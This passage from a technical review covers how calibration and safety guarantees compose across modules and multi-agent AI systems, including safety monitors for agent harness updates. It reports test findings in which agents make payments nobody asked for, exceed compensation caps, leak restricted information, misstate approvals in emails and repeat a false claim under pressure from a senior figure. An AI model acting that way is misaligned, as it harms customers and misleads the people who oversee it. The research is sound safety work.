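Because overconfidence is worse for safety than underconfidence, Ruchkin and colleagues recalibrated the monitors with a heavier penalty for overconfidence. For the underwater vehicle, this removed the product's overconfidence but raised its expected calibration error from 0.107 to 0.31. For the car, overconfidence hardly changed. The proven limits cover only two combined monitors, and extending them to three or more remains an open problem.

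### Contracts on a module's uncertainty

In CoCo, the importance of a monitor's calibration does not depend on how the rest of the system uses the monitor. Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, argue that an uncertainty estimate has meaning only in relation to the components that use it. They start by requiring that the whole system fail with probability below $\alpha$, then derive a requirement on one module.

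Let $l$ be a category that combines the module's stated uncertainty with its actual error, and $z$ the type of situation. The requirement is then

$$\sum_{z}\sum_{l} P(\text{failure} \mid l, z)\, P(l \mid z)\, P(z) < \alpha.$$

The engineers estimate the first factor by running the later modules on recorded data with many uncertainty values. The inequality then determines which distributions $P(l \mid z)$ are acceptable for the module.

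For example, suppose a module forecasts where another car will go, and a planner keeps a greater distance when the forecast is marked as uncertain. The planner fails in 1% of cases with a good forecast, 5% with a bad forecast marked as uncertain, and 40% with a bad forecast marked as certain. If 10% of forecasts are bad and the system may fail at most 2% of the time, the module must mark at least 83% of its bad forecasts as uncertain. If the planner ignored the markings and failed after 40% of all bad forecasts, the system would fail 4.9% of the time, however accurate the markings were.

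Deglurkar and colleagues applied the method to a driving system, using recorded traffic from Boston and Singapore, and to a Boeing system that warns pilots of vehicles on the runway. The method assumes that every module is deterministic and that the data represent the situations the system will meet. It produces an estimate without a margin for sampling error. It mainly requires computation, since the later modules have to run on every recorded case, usually many times.

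The equation is always true, but the estimated failure rates may not apply to a new forecasting module. They carry over only if the categories capture everything about the module's errors that matters to the planner. If the planner changes, the engineers have to estimate the rates again.

### Prediction sets passed through a program

Coverage has a simpler rule. Suppose two networks each read a handwritten digit and return a set of possible digits that contains the right one 95% of the time. A program adds the digits by trying every combination. If the sets are {3, 8} and {5}, the program returns {8, 13}. Its answer can miss the true sum only if at least one of the sets misses its digit, so by the union bound the program misses at most 10% of the time. In general,

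$$P(\text{the final set misses the truth}) \le \alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_k,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the miss rate of the $i$-th set. The rule requires each set to have its stated coverage on the cases the system meets, but it allows any dependence between the misses.

The same reasoning applies to networks in series. If the program runs a second network on every member of the first network's set, one of those runs normally uses the correct input. The second network's coverage therefore only has to hold for correct inputs, not for the first network's mistakes.

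The drawback is that the sets grow. To guarantee 90% for a program that reads 20 digits, each set needs 99.5% coverage. If every set contains two digits, there are about a million combinations. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) credits Ramalingam and colleagues with three earlier strategies for passing sets through programs, and offers a way to shrink the sets. Its method also predicts a set for the final answer directly, and uses this to revise the intermediate sets. For instance, if the direct set for the sum is {8, 9}, 13 is impossible and the first digit must be 3. This step relies on the direct set being right too, so a cautious designer would add its miss rate to the total.

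### Taking the lowest score

Some proposed rules are too simple to be mathematically valid. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) proposes attaching a machine-readable record to every component, with a safety score and the evidence for it. Software would combine the scores by fixed rules and block a release if the result is too low. For two models that vote, with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, Zhao suggests that a conservative rule might take the lower score, 0.6, but gives no proof.

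In Zhao's sample record, the robustness score is accuracy under attack. If the two scores are robust accuracies, the rule is not conservative. The share of inputs on which both models are robustly correct depends on how their failures overlap:

| Overlap of failures | Both robustly correct |
|---|---|
| The weaker model fails wherever the stronger one does | 60% |
| The failures are independent | 48% |
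| The models never fail on the same input | 40% |

On all other inputs, an attacker may be able to defeat the pair by fooling one model. If one model gives the right answer a probability of 55% and the attacker makes the other give a wrong answer 90%, the average favours the wrong answer. The pair's robust accuracy can therefore be as low as 40%, but its calculated score of 60% would pass a release threshold of 50%.

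The valid rule for two models is again $p_1 + p_2 - 1$, but the guarantee shrinks quickly as models are added. The National Academies reported in 2025 that robust accuracy on a well-established benchmark had not risen much above 70%. If each model scores 70%, two models are guaranteed to be robustly correct together on at least 40% of inputs, three on at least 10%, and four on none. The lowest individual score may well be a better estimate in practice. When Grefenstette and colleagues averaged two separately hardened networks, accuracy under attack rose slightly, although the valid rule would have guaranteed nothing.

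Another of Zhao's rules is sound. When a firm merges 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate with 2,000 that are 80% accurate, the rule gives the merged collection an accuracy of 92%. This figure is exact if each score is the share of documents that are accurate, because the documents do not affect each other.

Taking the lowest value can also be sound when the values are actions instead of scores. Kästner and colleagues mention self-driving cars in which each of several components suggests a speed and the car uses the lowest. If slower is always safer, the result is safe as long as at least one suggestion is.

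### Testing the assembled system

An end-to-end test makes these rules unnecessary, because its result already includes the effects of overlapping failures and of components that fit together badly. Kästner and colleagues consider such tests necessary even for ordinary software, because components that each meet their specifications can still interfere with each other.

The National Academies conclude that engineers have to rely on testing for systems with learned components, because formal methods cover only narrow kinds of attack and do not scale to large networks. They recommend dividing operating conditions into a catalogue of scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and requiring lower error rates where errors do more harm. They also recommend that a separate team collect the test data.

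Many tests are needed when failures have to be rare. If a system passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that it fails less than once in a million cases therefore takes about three million tests without a failure, and repeating this for each scenario in a catalogue multiplies that number. Vin and colleagues point out that any change to the system also invalidates the earlier tests, whereas contracts limit retesting to the parts that changed.

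A system can also pass a test for the wrong reasons. The National Academies describe a classifier that told bears from dogs by using snow in the background. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* discusses a similar problem in systems that apply rules to a network's output. The network can learn wrong intermediate concepts that still lead to right answers on the training data. A test of final answers on similar data would not detect this.

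Finally, test cases have to resemble the cases the system will encounter in use. To test whether a system notices unfamiliar objects, engineers withhold some known kinds of object from training and check whether it flags them as new. The error rate is valid only if these objects are representative of the new ones the system will encounter later, and the National Academies stress that nobody can check this before deployment. Contracts do not solve this problem, because the tests behind a perception module's contract depend on the same assumption.

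## Confidence passed along a chain of modules, from 2024

Suppose an agent completes a task in five steps, all of which must succeed. It gets each step right 90% of the time and states 90% confidence each time, so its confidence in the steps is perfectly calibrated. Its chance of completing the task still depends on how the failures are related:

| Failures of different steps | Chance that all five steps succeed |
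|---|---|
| Always happen together | 90% |
| Are independent | 59% |
| Never happen in the same task | 50% |

The simplest estimate is the product of the five confidences, $0.9^5$, or 59%. This is correct if the failures are independent, but that can't be determined from the step confidences alone. With ten such steps the product is 35%, and the true chance could be anything from 0% to 90%. Whether multiplying calibrated forecasts spoils their calibration depends on how the failures are related, whereas averaging them always does if the forecasts ever differ.

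### When multiplying is exact

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, prove the point with two steps that depend on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so the product is 25%. If both succeed on heads, the true chance is 50%, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it is zero. For any two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$,

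$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

For two steps at 90%, this is $0.81 + 0.09\rho$.

Multiplication is always exact if each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. If the steps always fail together, these chances are 90% for the first step and 100% for the other four, which gives 90%. If no two steps ever fail on the same task, the chances are 9/10, 8/9, 7/8, 6/7 and 5/6, which gives 50%. The same rule made it possible to audit each hiring stage on the people who reach it.

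Estimating these chances takes a lot of data, because few long runs are error-free. If an agent gets 95% of its steps right and the errors are independent, only 8% of runs reach the fiftieth step without an error.

The calculation also assumes that a failed step ruins the task, but many agents can try again. If the agent in the first example can retry each failed step once, and the retries are independent, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the task succeeds 95% of the time, which is above the range in the table.

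One could instead count a step as successful only if the task can still succeed after it. Lin and colleagues argue that this removes the problem but requires labels that nobody can observe while the agent is running. Even then, multiplying the steps' success probabilities would be wrong. If each of two steps independently ruins the task 10% of the time, the task can still succeed after the first step in 90% of runs and after the second in 81%. The 81% already accounts for both steps, so multiplying it by 90% counts the first step twice and gives 73%, which is too low.

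### Confidence after a filter

Gating can make a confidence wrong even when no confidences are multiplied. Suppose a model cannot distinguish between two equally common kinds of case, one with a true rate of 90% and the other with 30%. It gives every case 60%, which is calibrated because the true rates average 60%. If an earlier filter passes only the second kind, the model still gives 60%, but the true rate is now 30%. If the filter passes one case of the first kind for every three of the second, the true rate is 45%.

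The model and its confidence are the same in all of these cases, so testing the model on the original mix cannot reveal the error. An engineer can correct it by recalibrating the model on the cases that pass the filter, but must repeat this whenever the filter changes.

Filters of this kind are common in systems built on language models. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that send a question to a more powerful model only if a cheaper model's confidence in its answer is low. The powerful model then receives mostly hard questions, and its confidence may be too high on these even if it was calibrated on questions in general.

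### A robot and a moving obstacle

Dependence also matters when components report a margin of error instead of a probability. Baral (2026), in *Marginal Calibration Does Not Compose*, studied a simulated robot in which one module estimates an obstacle's position $p$ and another estimates its velocity $v$. The robot predicts that the obstacle will be at $p + Hv$ after $H$ seconds.

Both modules make normally distributed errors, with standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_v$ that they report correctly. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors, the variance of the prediction's error is

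$$\sigma_p^2 + H^2\sigma_v^2 + 2H\rho\,\sigma_p\sigma_v.$$

If the robot treats the errors as independent, it leaves out the last term. Baral set $\sigma_p$ to 0.3 metres, $\sigma_v$ to 0.2 metres per second and $H$ to 3 seconds, so the variance is $0.45 + 0.36\rho$. Without the last term, the robot calculates that the obstacle will be within 1.31 metres of the predicted position 95% of the time. The correct distance is 1.72 metres if $\rho = 0.9$ and 0.70 metres if $\rho = -0.9$.

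A positive correlation can easily arise. Suppose the velocity module subtracts the previous position measurement from the latest one and divides by the time between them. If the latest measurement is too high, both the position and the velocity come out too high. With independent measurement errors of equal size, the correlation is 0.71. With Baral's other numbers, the robot's 95% interval would then contain the true value only 88% of the time.

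Baral proves that no rule based only on the two modules' separate uncertainties can be calibrated in every case. The modules can report the same uncertainties in two situations where their errors are related differently, so that the prediction's error has a different distribution in each. The rule must give the same answer in both situations, and that answer cannot match both distributions. The argument does not require normal distributions, and a better formula or more data on each module alone would not help.

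### What the dependence does to the robot

In the simulation, the robot crosses the obstacle's path. Five times a second it calculates the risk of a collision, and it waits if the risk is 5% or more. Baral compared four ways to calculate the uncertainty, using 300,000 samples to measure coverage and 30,000 crossings to count collisions:

| Correlation | Assumption about the errors | Coverage (target 95%) | Collisions per 10,000 trials | Average steps spent waiting |
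|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | Independent | 99.98% | 1.7 | 10.9 |
| −0.9 | Correlation estimated from data | 95.18% | 160.3 | 6.7 |
| −0.9 | True correlation known | 94.98% | 164.0 | 6.7 |
| −0.9 | Worst case | 100.00% | 0.0 | 14.3 |
| +0.9 | Independent | 86.46% | 39.7 | 12.4 |
| +0.9 | Correlation estimated from data | 95.25% | 7.7 | 15.4 |
| +0.9 | True correlation known | 95.00% | 8.7 | 14.9 |
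| +0.9 | Worst case | 95.50% | 7.3 | 15.2 |

The modules' own coverage stayed within 0.06 points of 95% throughout. With a correlation of 0.9, a robot that assumed independence had 39.7 collisions per 10,000 trials, compared with 8.7 for one that was given the correlation. The robot that assumed independence also had more collisions than the other when Baral changed the risk limit to 1% or 10%.

With a correlation of −0.9, the better-calibrated robot had nearly 100 times as many collisions as the one that assumed independence. The robot that assumed independence was safer here only because it overestimated its uncertainty. The better-calibrated robot had lower, more accurate uncertainty estimates, so it waited less and took more of the risks that the 5% limit allows. Calibration makes the estimated risk match the actual risk, but the designer still has to choose a limit that is low enough.

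### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to estimate the correlation. To do this, engineers need cases in which they know both modules' errors at the same moment, so separate test sets are not enough. In Baral's simulation, 250 such cases brought coverage within 2 points of the target in over 92% of repetitions, and 1,000 cases did so nearly every time.

Engineers without joint data can use the upper limit on the standard deviation of the prediction's error, which is $\sigma_p + H\sigma_v$, or 0.9 metres here. This adds little delay if the errors are strongly and positively correlated, but with a correlation of −0.9 the robot waited more than twice as long as necessary. If engineers can be sure that the correlation is no higher than 0.5, the limit falls to 0.79 metres, compared with 0.67 under independence.

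In *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) use the same two formulas for pipelines of two AI agents and recommend reporting both results. In their example, the standard deviation is 0.072 assuming independence and 0.096 in the worst case. These numbers describe uncertainty about the agents' quality scores, not about whether the pipeline will complete a task.

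Engineers can also calibrate the final prediction directly, for example by recording how far the obstacle ends up from the predicted position. This avoids modeling the dependence but requires data from the assembled system.

Baral stresses that a simulation of two modules with normally distributed errors demonstrates the mechanism but does not measure the size of the effect in real robots. The errors of an obstacle detector and a neural network that predicts paths may be related differently in daylight than at night, so a single correlation could not describe them. Baral considers it impractical to estimate the full joint distribution and proposes calibrating only the quantity that matters for the task, such as the collision risk, separately for each type of situation.

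### Open questions for language-model systems

Language-model agents also work in chains. The model chooses an action such as a web search, reads the result and chooses the next action, often dozens of times. Xia and colleagues reviewed how such systems pass on information about uncertainty, and list three formal questions that remain open:

- Under what conditions does a confidence stay calibrated when a system combines it with others? Results about ensembles do not carry over directly, because an agent may have to combine token probabilities, a checker's score and a measure of how relevant a search result is.
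- What has to be true for confidence to pass correctly from one model to another? It should stay calibrated, and the receiving model should treat it as being about the same thing.
- When does a confidence keep its meaning after a system has converted, stored or reworded it?

Baral's proof partly answers the first question, since it rules out any condition that concerns only the separate uncertainties. The other two questions go beyond calibration. For example, a checker may score one paragraph, and a later component may treat that as the score for the whole answer. Or one developer may design a score only to rank answers, and another may use it to decide which answers to send without review. Xia and colleagues argue that such changes in a score's meaning matter as much as poor calibration, and that testing the original score will not reveal them.

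### Measured dependence in agents

Lin and colleagues measured how an agent's errors are related in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has up to 50 steps to do a chore. They ran a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, 512 times on 134 different games. A planning program with access to the solution calculated the distance to the goal after each step, and they counted a step as correct if it did not increase this distance.

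The errors tended to occur together. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gives 49%, but the agent got through 20 steps without an error 62% of the time. For 50 steps the figures are 14% and 27%. Some of this clustering arises because games differ in difficulty. A weak correlation remained when Lin and colleagues compared repeated attempts at the same game, and it was much stronger with stricter definitions of a correct step.

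Agents often undid their mistakes but rarely recovered in time. After the first error, the remaining distance returned to its earlier value in about 60% of runs, but the agent completed the task in only 10%. A second model, Llama-3.1-8B, had similar results.

Poor calibration of individual steps can matter more than dependence between them. If five independent steps each have a stated confidence of 95% but a success rate of 90%, the 5-point gap per step grows to 18 points for the whole task. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues had a model answer sets of four unrelated questions. Its calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the product of the four confidences. In the one version of the test where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence in the single answers contributed about 47 points to the product's error, and dependence about 5.

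### Asking about the whole task

Lin and colleagues also asked the agent at each step how likely it was to complete the whole task. They compared its answers with the product of the step confidences so far, and with an estimate based only on the number of steps taken. Besides ALFWorld, they used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles. Each cell in the table gives the calibration error, followed by a ranking score. The ranking score is the chance that a step from a successful run gets a higher estimate than a step from a failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

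| Estimate | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of step confidences | 0.084, 0.630 | 0.193, 0.732 | 0.093, 0.662 |
| Stated confidence in the whole task | 0.125, 0.591 | 0.209, 0.533 | 0.650, 0.293 |
| The same, recalibrated | 0.028, 0.588 | 0.008, 0.549 | below 0.001, 0.498 |
| Number of steps taken | 0.046, 0.562 | 0.021, 0.755 | 0.009, 0.768 |

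Asking about the whole task did not help by itself. The product has no general justification, but it did better on both measures in all three tests. The difference on HotpotQA may be due to chance. An estimate based on the number of steps was better calibrated than either. It also ranked runs best in ALFWorld, because successful runs tend to end early and failing ones continue until the limit.

Recalibrating the agent's answers on runs with known outcomes nearly eliminated the calibration error but did little to improve the ranking. For Llama, the recalibrated estimate was almost constant at about 11%, the share of all steps that belonged to successful runs, so it was calibrated but useless for deciding which runs to stop. On HotpotQA, recalibrating with 25 labelled runs improved calibration about three-quarters of the time, and using 200 improved it almost every time.

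Errors in opposite directions also cancel out in the overall figures. On HotpotQA, the agent's confidence in the whole task was 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Recalibrating all the steps together left the late overconfidence almost unchanged, though a warning would be most useful at those late steps. A larger commercial model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered more of the questions correctly but was overconfident at every step, with a calibration error of 0.248.

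### Combining the steps in other ways

Researchers have tried several alternatives to the product. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) considers the last step's confidence, the lowest confidence of any step and the average across steps. In the example at the start of this section, all three equal 90%, which is right only if failures always happen together.

*SAUP* (2024) weights each step according to the agent's situation. The version that learns these weights needs hand-labelled data, which takes time to collect and may not suit more complex tasks. The method also relies on accurate estimates of each step's uncertainty.

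Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, add the uncertainty that a step inherits from earlier decisions. If $y_t$ is the decision at step $t$ and $x$ the task, then

$$H(y_t \mid x) = H(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}, x) + I(y_t;\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1} \mid x).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures how spread out the possible decisions are, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much the earlier decisions determine this one. Suppose an agent is equally likely to open either of two files, and then always makes the same edit to the file it opened. Once the file is open, the edit seems certain, so the first term is zero. All the uncertainty about the edit is in the second term, which a method that examines each step alone would miss.

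Duan and colleagues estimate the second term by running the agent several times and comparing its alternative decisions at each step. On tasks in the Linux operating system, their method's ranking score averaged 0.771 over five models, compared with 0.748 for the best method that averages step uncertainties. On a set of questions that require several facts, the scores were 0.628 and 0.593. On the Linux tasks, leaving out the inherited uncertainty lowered each model's score by 4 to 7 points.

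The gain is modest, and the method needs many samples. The default is ten runs with ten samples per step, which comes to 500 samples for a five-step task. Duan and colleagues tested only how well the scores rank runs, so a developer would still have to convert the scores into calibrated probabilities.

### Calibrating the final outcome

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, train a classifier to predict the final outcome from the whole run. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, calculates 48 numbers from the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote. These include how confidence changed between steps, how much it varied within a step, and its level at the beginning and end. A logistic regression turns these numbers into a probability of success.

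The table gives calibration errors on three tests, SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions).

| Confidence estimate | SimpleQA | GPQA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the agent | 0.121 | 0.454 | 0.656 |
| Word probabilities, last step | 0.101 | 0.424 | 0.686 |
| Word probabilities, average of all steps | 0.110 | 0.414 | 0.685 |
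| The same average, with temperature scaling | 0.077 | 0.136 | 0.433 |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration | 0.068 | 0.102 | 0.031 |

On the first two tests, temperature scaling achieved most of the improvement with a single adjustable number, so most of the benefit came from recalibrating on final outcomes, not from the extra information. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra information made a large difference. The agent fails most of these questions, and temperature scaling can lower a high confidence towards 50% but not below it. The new method also ranked runs better than the simpler methods on all three tests.

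The method worked well with only 100 to 400 labelled runs, but those runs have to resemble the new task. After training on SimpleQA, it had an error of 0.070 on HotpotQA, slightly better than after training on HotpotQA itself, but an error of 0.304 on GPQA, three times as high as after training on GPQA. Training on seven other datasets together gave an error of 0.118 on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. Training on GAIA itself gave a higher error, 0.142, but a better ranking.

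The method also needs the word probabilities, which some providers do not offer. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) estimates a coding agent's chance of success from the model's internal activations, which normally requires access to the model itself.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, instead trained an agent to output better confidences. At each step the agent outputs a confidence $c$ that it will complete the task. After the run, it receives a reward of $1 - (c - Y)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if not. The average reward is highest when $c$ equals the agent's true chance of success. If that chance is 60%, a confidence of 60% gives an average reward of 0.76, and a confidence of 90% gives 0.67.

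In ALFWorld, this training reduced the calibration error of a small 2024 model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.42 to below 0.12 without making it worse at the tasks. It also improved the ranking of runs during the first three steps by 5 to 10 points, depending on the version of the reward. An agent rewarded only for stating its confidence in the right format improved by 2 points, which may be due to chance.

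Hathidara also tested what the agent had learned. On recorded runs in two of three environments, an estimate based only on the step number and the length of the agent's output ranked steps at least as well as the trained confidence did. Some of the improvement remained after Hathidara removed the influence of both. In live runs, the trained agent mostly recognised from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail. It was much less able to tell a successful attempt from a failing one at the same task, which a supervisor would need to know to decide whether to stop a run and start again.

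## Agents assembled from separately tested parts, from 2024

Chains of agents can misjudge their chance of success even if their confidence in each step is calibrated, and a group of language models can be more biased than any of its members. Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) extends the argument from these measurable properties to safety in general: "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

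Proving such a claim requires a definition of safety. In one simple definition, a system is safe if it cannot cause any outcome on a list of forbidden outcomes.

### Two capabilities and one forbidden result

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that this kind of safety does not compose. Suppose a hospital has one agent that can read patient records and another that can publish pages on its website. The forbidden result is a patient record on the public site. The first agent can't publish anything and the second has no records, so neither can cause this alone, but together they can. In symbols, the agents hold the capabilities $u_1$ and $u_2$, and the rule

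$$\{u_1, u_2\} \to f$$

means that anyone with both can bring about the forbidden result $f$. This one example is the whole proof. The coin-toss example for differential privacy, in which two outputs reveal a person's answer only together, has the same structure.

The failure can occur only if some rule has at least two requirements. If every rule had only one, each chain of steps would start from a single capability. The agent holding that capability could reach the result alone, so a group of safe agents would always be safe.

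*AgentRFC* (2026) makes a similar argument about protocols, the rules by which agents exchange messages and use tools. A security property may hold for each of two protocols but fail once a bridge connects them.

### Computing what a group can reach

Real systems have many rules, and a forbidden result may be several steps away. Let $A$ be the set of capabilities that a group starts with, and let a rule $(S,T)$ mean that anyone who has everything in $S$ can obtain everything in $T$. The closure of $A$ is the smallest set that contains $A$ and, whenever it contains all of $S$, also contains $T$. A program can compute it in rounds:

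$$C_0 = A, \qquad C_{i+1} = C_i \cup \bigcup_{(S,T):\; S \subseteq C_i} T.$$

The program stops when a round adds nothing new. The group is safe if the final set contains nothing forbidden. If the program counts how many of each rule's requirements are still unmet, its running time grows only in proportion to the total size of the rules.

Spera illustrates the method with a travel service, whose first rounds look like this:

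| Round | New capability | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Understand the request, retrieve the customer's profile | – |
| 1 | Search flights, search hotels, check visa rules | Understand the request |
| 2 | Find the best price | Profile, flight search, hotel search |
| 3 | Book the flight | Best price, visa check |

Suppose the company forbids its agents to book flights without a person's approval. An agent that starts with only the ability to understand requests can go on to do the searches and the visa check but cannot book, and one that starts with only the ability to retrieve profiles gains no new capabilities. Together they can book a flight in the third round. No rule links their two starting capabilities directly to the booking, so someone who only compared the agents' permissions could easily miss the problem.

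Spera proposes listing in advance every minimal set of capabilities that leads to a forbidden result, for systems where agents often join and leave. A group is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include one of these sets. But if a forbidden result has 20 requirements and either of two tools can supply each one, the list contains more than a million sets.

Spera also states that recognising one of these smallest sets is coNP-complete, which would make a fast method unlikely. That can't be right unless P = NP, because one closure computation shows whether a set is unsafe, and one more for each capability shows whether removing that capability makes the set safe.

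### How much the theorem adds

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old. It follows from results about logical rules published in 1976, and security researchers have studied for decades how combined permissions can give people more power than anyone intended. Spera works at Minerva CQ and holds a provisional patent on the method, and so has a commercial interest in how much the theorem matters. This doesn't affect the proof, which is easy to check.

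Spera's conclusion that better component design cannot fix the problem is too strong. The hospital could build a publishing agent that rejects any page containing patient data, and the forbidden rule would no longer hold. The model cannot directly represent such a filter, because adding a capability can only increase what a group can reach. An engineer would have to account for the filter by deleting the rule.

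The method also treats all of a group's capabilities as pooled, so it counts two agents as unsafe even if they cannot exchange anything. If a rule is missing, the method can instead count a dangerous group as safe.

Under Spera's definition, a system is unsafe if any possible sequence of steps leads to a forbidden result, even if no agent has ever taken those steps. Nothing elsewhere in the system can compensate. Adversarial robustness is similar, because a single harmful change is enough to violate it. Parity and calibration, by contrast, concern rates over many cases. A single rejected applicant doesn't violate parity, and errors can cancel, as when two hiring stages that are unfair in opposite directions give a fair result. Testers can estimate a rate from a sample of runs, but no number of harmless runs proves that a forbidden result is unreachable.

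For the same reason, the theorem cannot predict how often a group will fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as an open question whether theory can determine when a group of agents is more or less reliable than its members.

### Joint requirements in recorded tool use

Spera also measured how common rules with several requirements are, using 900 records of tasks that involve several software tools, drawn from two public collections. At least one step needed two or more things at once in 47.4% of the ToolBench records and 36.5% of the TaskBench records, or 42.6% overall.

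A program identified these steps in ToolBench. Two people checked a tenth of the ToolBench records by hand and mostly agreed with each other. TaskBench came with labels showing which steps depend on which. Spera plans to repeat the measurement on two more collections with independent labels.

The 42.6% is the share of records with joint requirements, which are a normal part of useful work, such as needing both a price and a visa check to book a flight. It is not a rate of harm, because harm also requires that the result be forbidden, that separate agents hold the requirements, that the agents combine them, and that no safeguard stops them. Spera measured none of these conditions and says the data do not show any incident in a real product. If one in a hundred of the joint requirements led to something forbidden, about 0.4% of records would be affected, but the data are equally compatible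 with zero.

### Updates that are unsafe only together

*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) tests more directly whether updates to an agent's harness that are safe separately can be unsafe together. The harness is the software around the agent's language model, and it holds the agent's memory, instructions, reusable procedures and tools. Some agents now update their own harness as they gain experience. The study used the same language model throughout, Qwen3-32B, and nobody designed the updates to cause harm.

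For each pair of updates, Zhang and colleagues ran the agent on the same request in four configurations: with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. They counted a pair as eligible only if the agent was safe in the first three and could still do its task with either update alone. Any new violation with both updates then counted as a failure of the combination.

Three updates give eight on-off combinations: none, three single updates, three pairs, and all three. Here, all but the last had to be safe and leave the agent able to do its task. For example, three updates might give an agent a memory containing a customer's account number, an instruction to finish tasks without asking, and a tool for sending money. If the customer asked only how large a refund would be, the agent might pay it. If any one of the updates were missing, the agent would lack the account number, ask first,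 or have no way to pay.

The tests used three existing benchmarks. AgentDojo, from 2024, supplied a simulated bank. Agent-SafetyBench, also from 2024, covers many kinds of tools and risks, and Agent Security Bench has agents in ten roles, including ones in finance, law and medicine.

| Benchmark | Eligible pairs | Unsafe only together | Eligible triples | Unsafe only with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
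| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | – | – |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

Altogether, 43 failures appeared with pairs of updates and 18 appeared only with all three. The 18 are more worrying because testing every pair would have missed them. Agent-SafetyBench had only 9 eligible triples, too few for a meaningful test.

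The percentages would be a poor guide to how common such failures are in deployed agents, which Zhang and colleagues did not aim to estimate. On AgentDojo, the requests were 60 variants of one question about a refund, and every pair included the same new tool, so the 22 failures there may have only a few distinct causes.

Some cases may also be due to chance. If an agent misbehaved in 1% of its runs regardless of its updates, about 1% of eligible pairs would wrongly appear to fail because the updates were combined. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by inspecting the agent's actions in each failed run for evidence that the updates had together caused the violation.

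Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With ten updates to each of three parts of the harness, and at most one used from each part, there are 300 pairs and 1,000 triples. One more update adds 120 combinations. Retesting the whole agent after each update is only a partial solution. SHE, a method that does this, still left 6 failures on AgentDojo and 5 on Agent Security Bench. Two updates can pass such a test if none of its requests activates both.

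Zhang and colleagues instead built a monitor that lists groups of updates that might interact, and checks an action only when all the updates in a group are active. With the monitor, 2 failures remained on AgentDojo, none on Agent-SafetyBench and 1 on Agent Security Bench. Checking every action left only 1 failure, on AgentDojo, but added 81 to 140 seconds per task, compared with 20 to 33 for the monitor.

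### Agents in simulated companies

In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft and two universities, tested groups of agents doing office work. They built five simulated workflows and ran them with ten language models, for 1,158 runs in total. In one workflow, several customer-service agents could each pay a customer compensation up to their own limit, but the company also capped the total per customer.

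| Workflow | Failure | Runs with the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Permitted payments together exceed the cap | 47 of 60 |
| Request passed to a specialist | Restricted information reaches someone not entitled to it | 70 of 90 |
| Contract review | The contract goes to a reviewer without the relevant policy | 149 of 240 |
| Sales discount | The final email misstates whether the discount was approved or submitted for approval | 38 of 150 |

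The compensation agents could look up earlier payments, but they did so less often under pressure to perform. The failure therefore came from an incomplete requirement on each agent. A contract requiring every agent to check the running total before paying would protect the cap, as long as no two agents paid at the same moment.

The fifth workflow shows most clearly that one participant can change another's behaviour. An agent had to find the cause of a technical incident after someone had wrongly blamed a supplier. It publicly repeated the same false claim in 1.7% of runs when an intern made it, and in 20% when a vice-president with power over the agent made it.

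No model was the safest in all five workflows. Grok 4.3 sent a misleading email in only 1 of 15 runs, but disclosed restricted information in all 9 runs of a different workflow. Ma and colleagues designed the workflows to make failures visible, so these rates are not estimates of how often agents fail in ordinary companies.

They also used AI agents to diagnose the failures and repair the workflows. To stop the disclosures, for example, the repaired system passed the requester's permissions along with each request. In 100 new runs across the five workflows, the original failures occurred only 3 times. But new audits of these runs produced 30 other findings, about half operational failures and most of the rest related risks. They tested each repair in only 20 runs, all with one model, and no failures in 20 runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

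### Testing groups of agents in 2026

Government bodies have begun to recommend tests of this kind. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, advise organisations to "test the system, not its components". They recommend starting in a closed environment with few agents and few permitted actions, then gradually making the environment more realistic. They also suggest introducing faults on purpose, such as a delayed reply or a corrupted message, to learn whether the system contains them or makes them worse.

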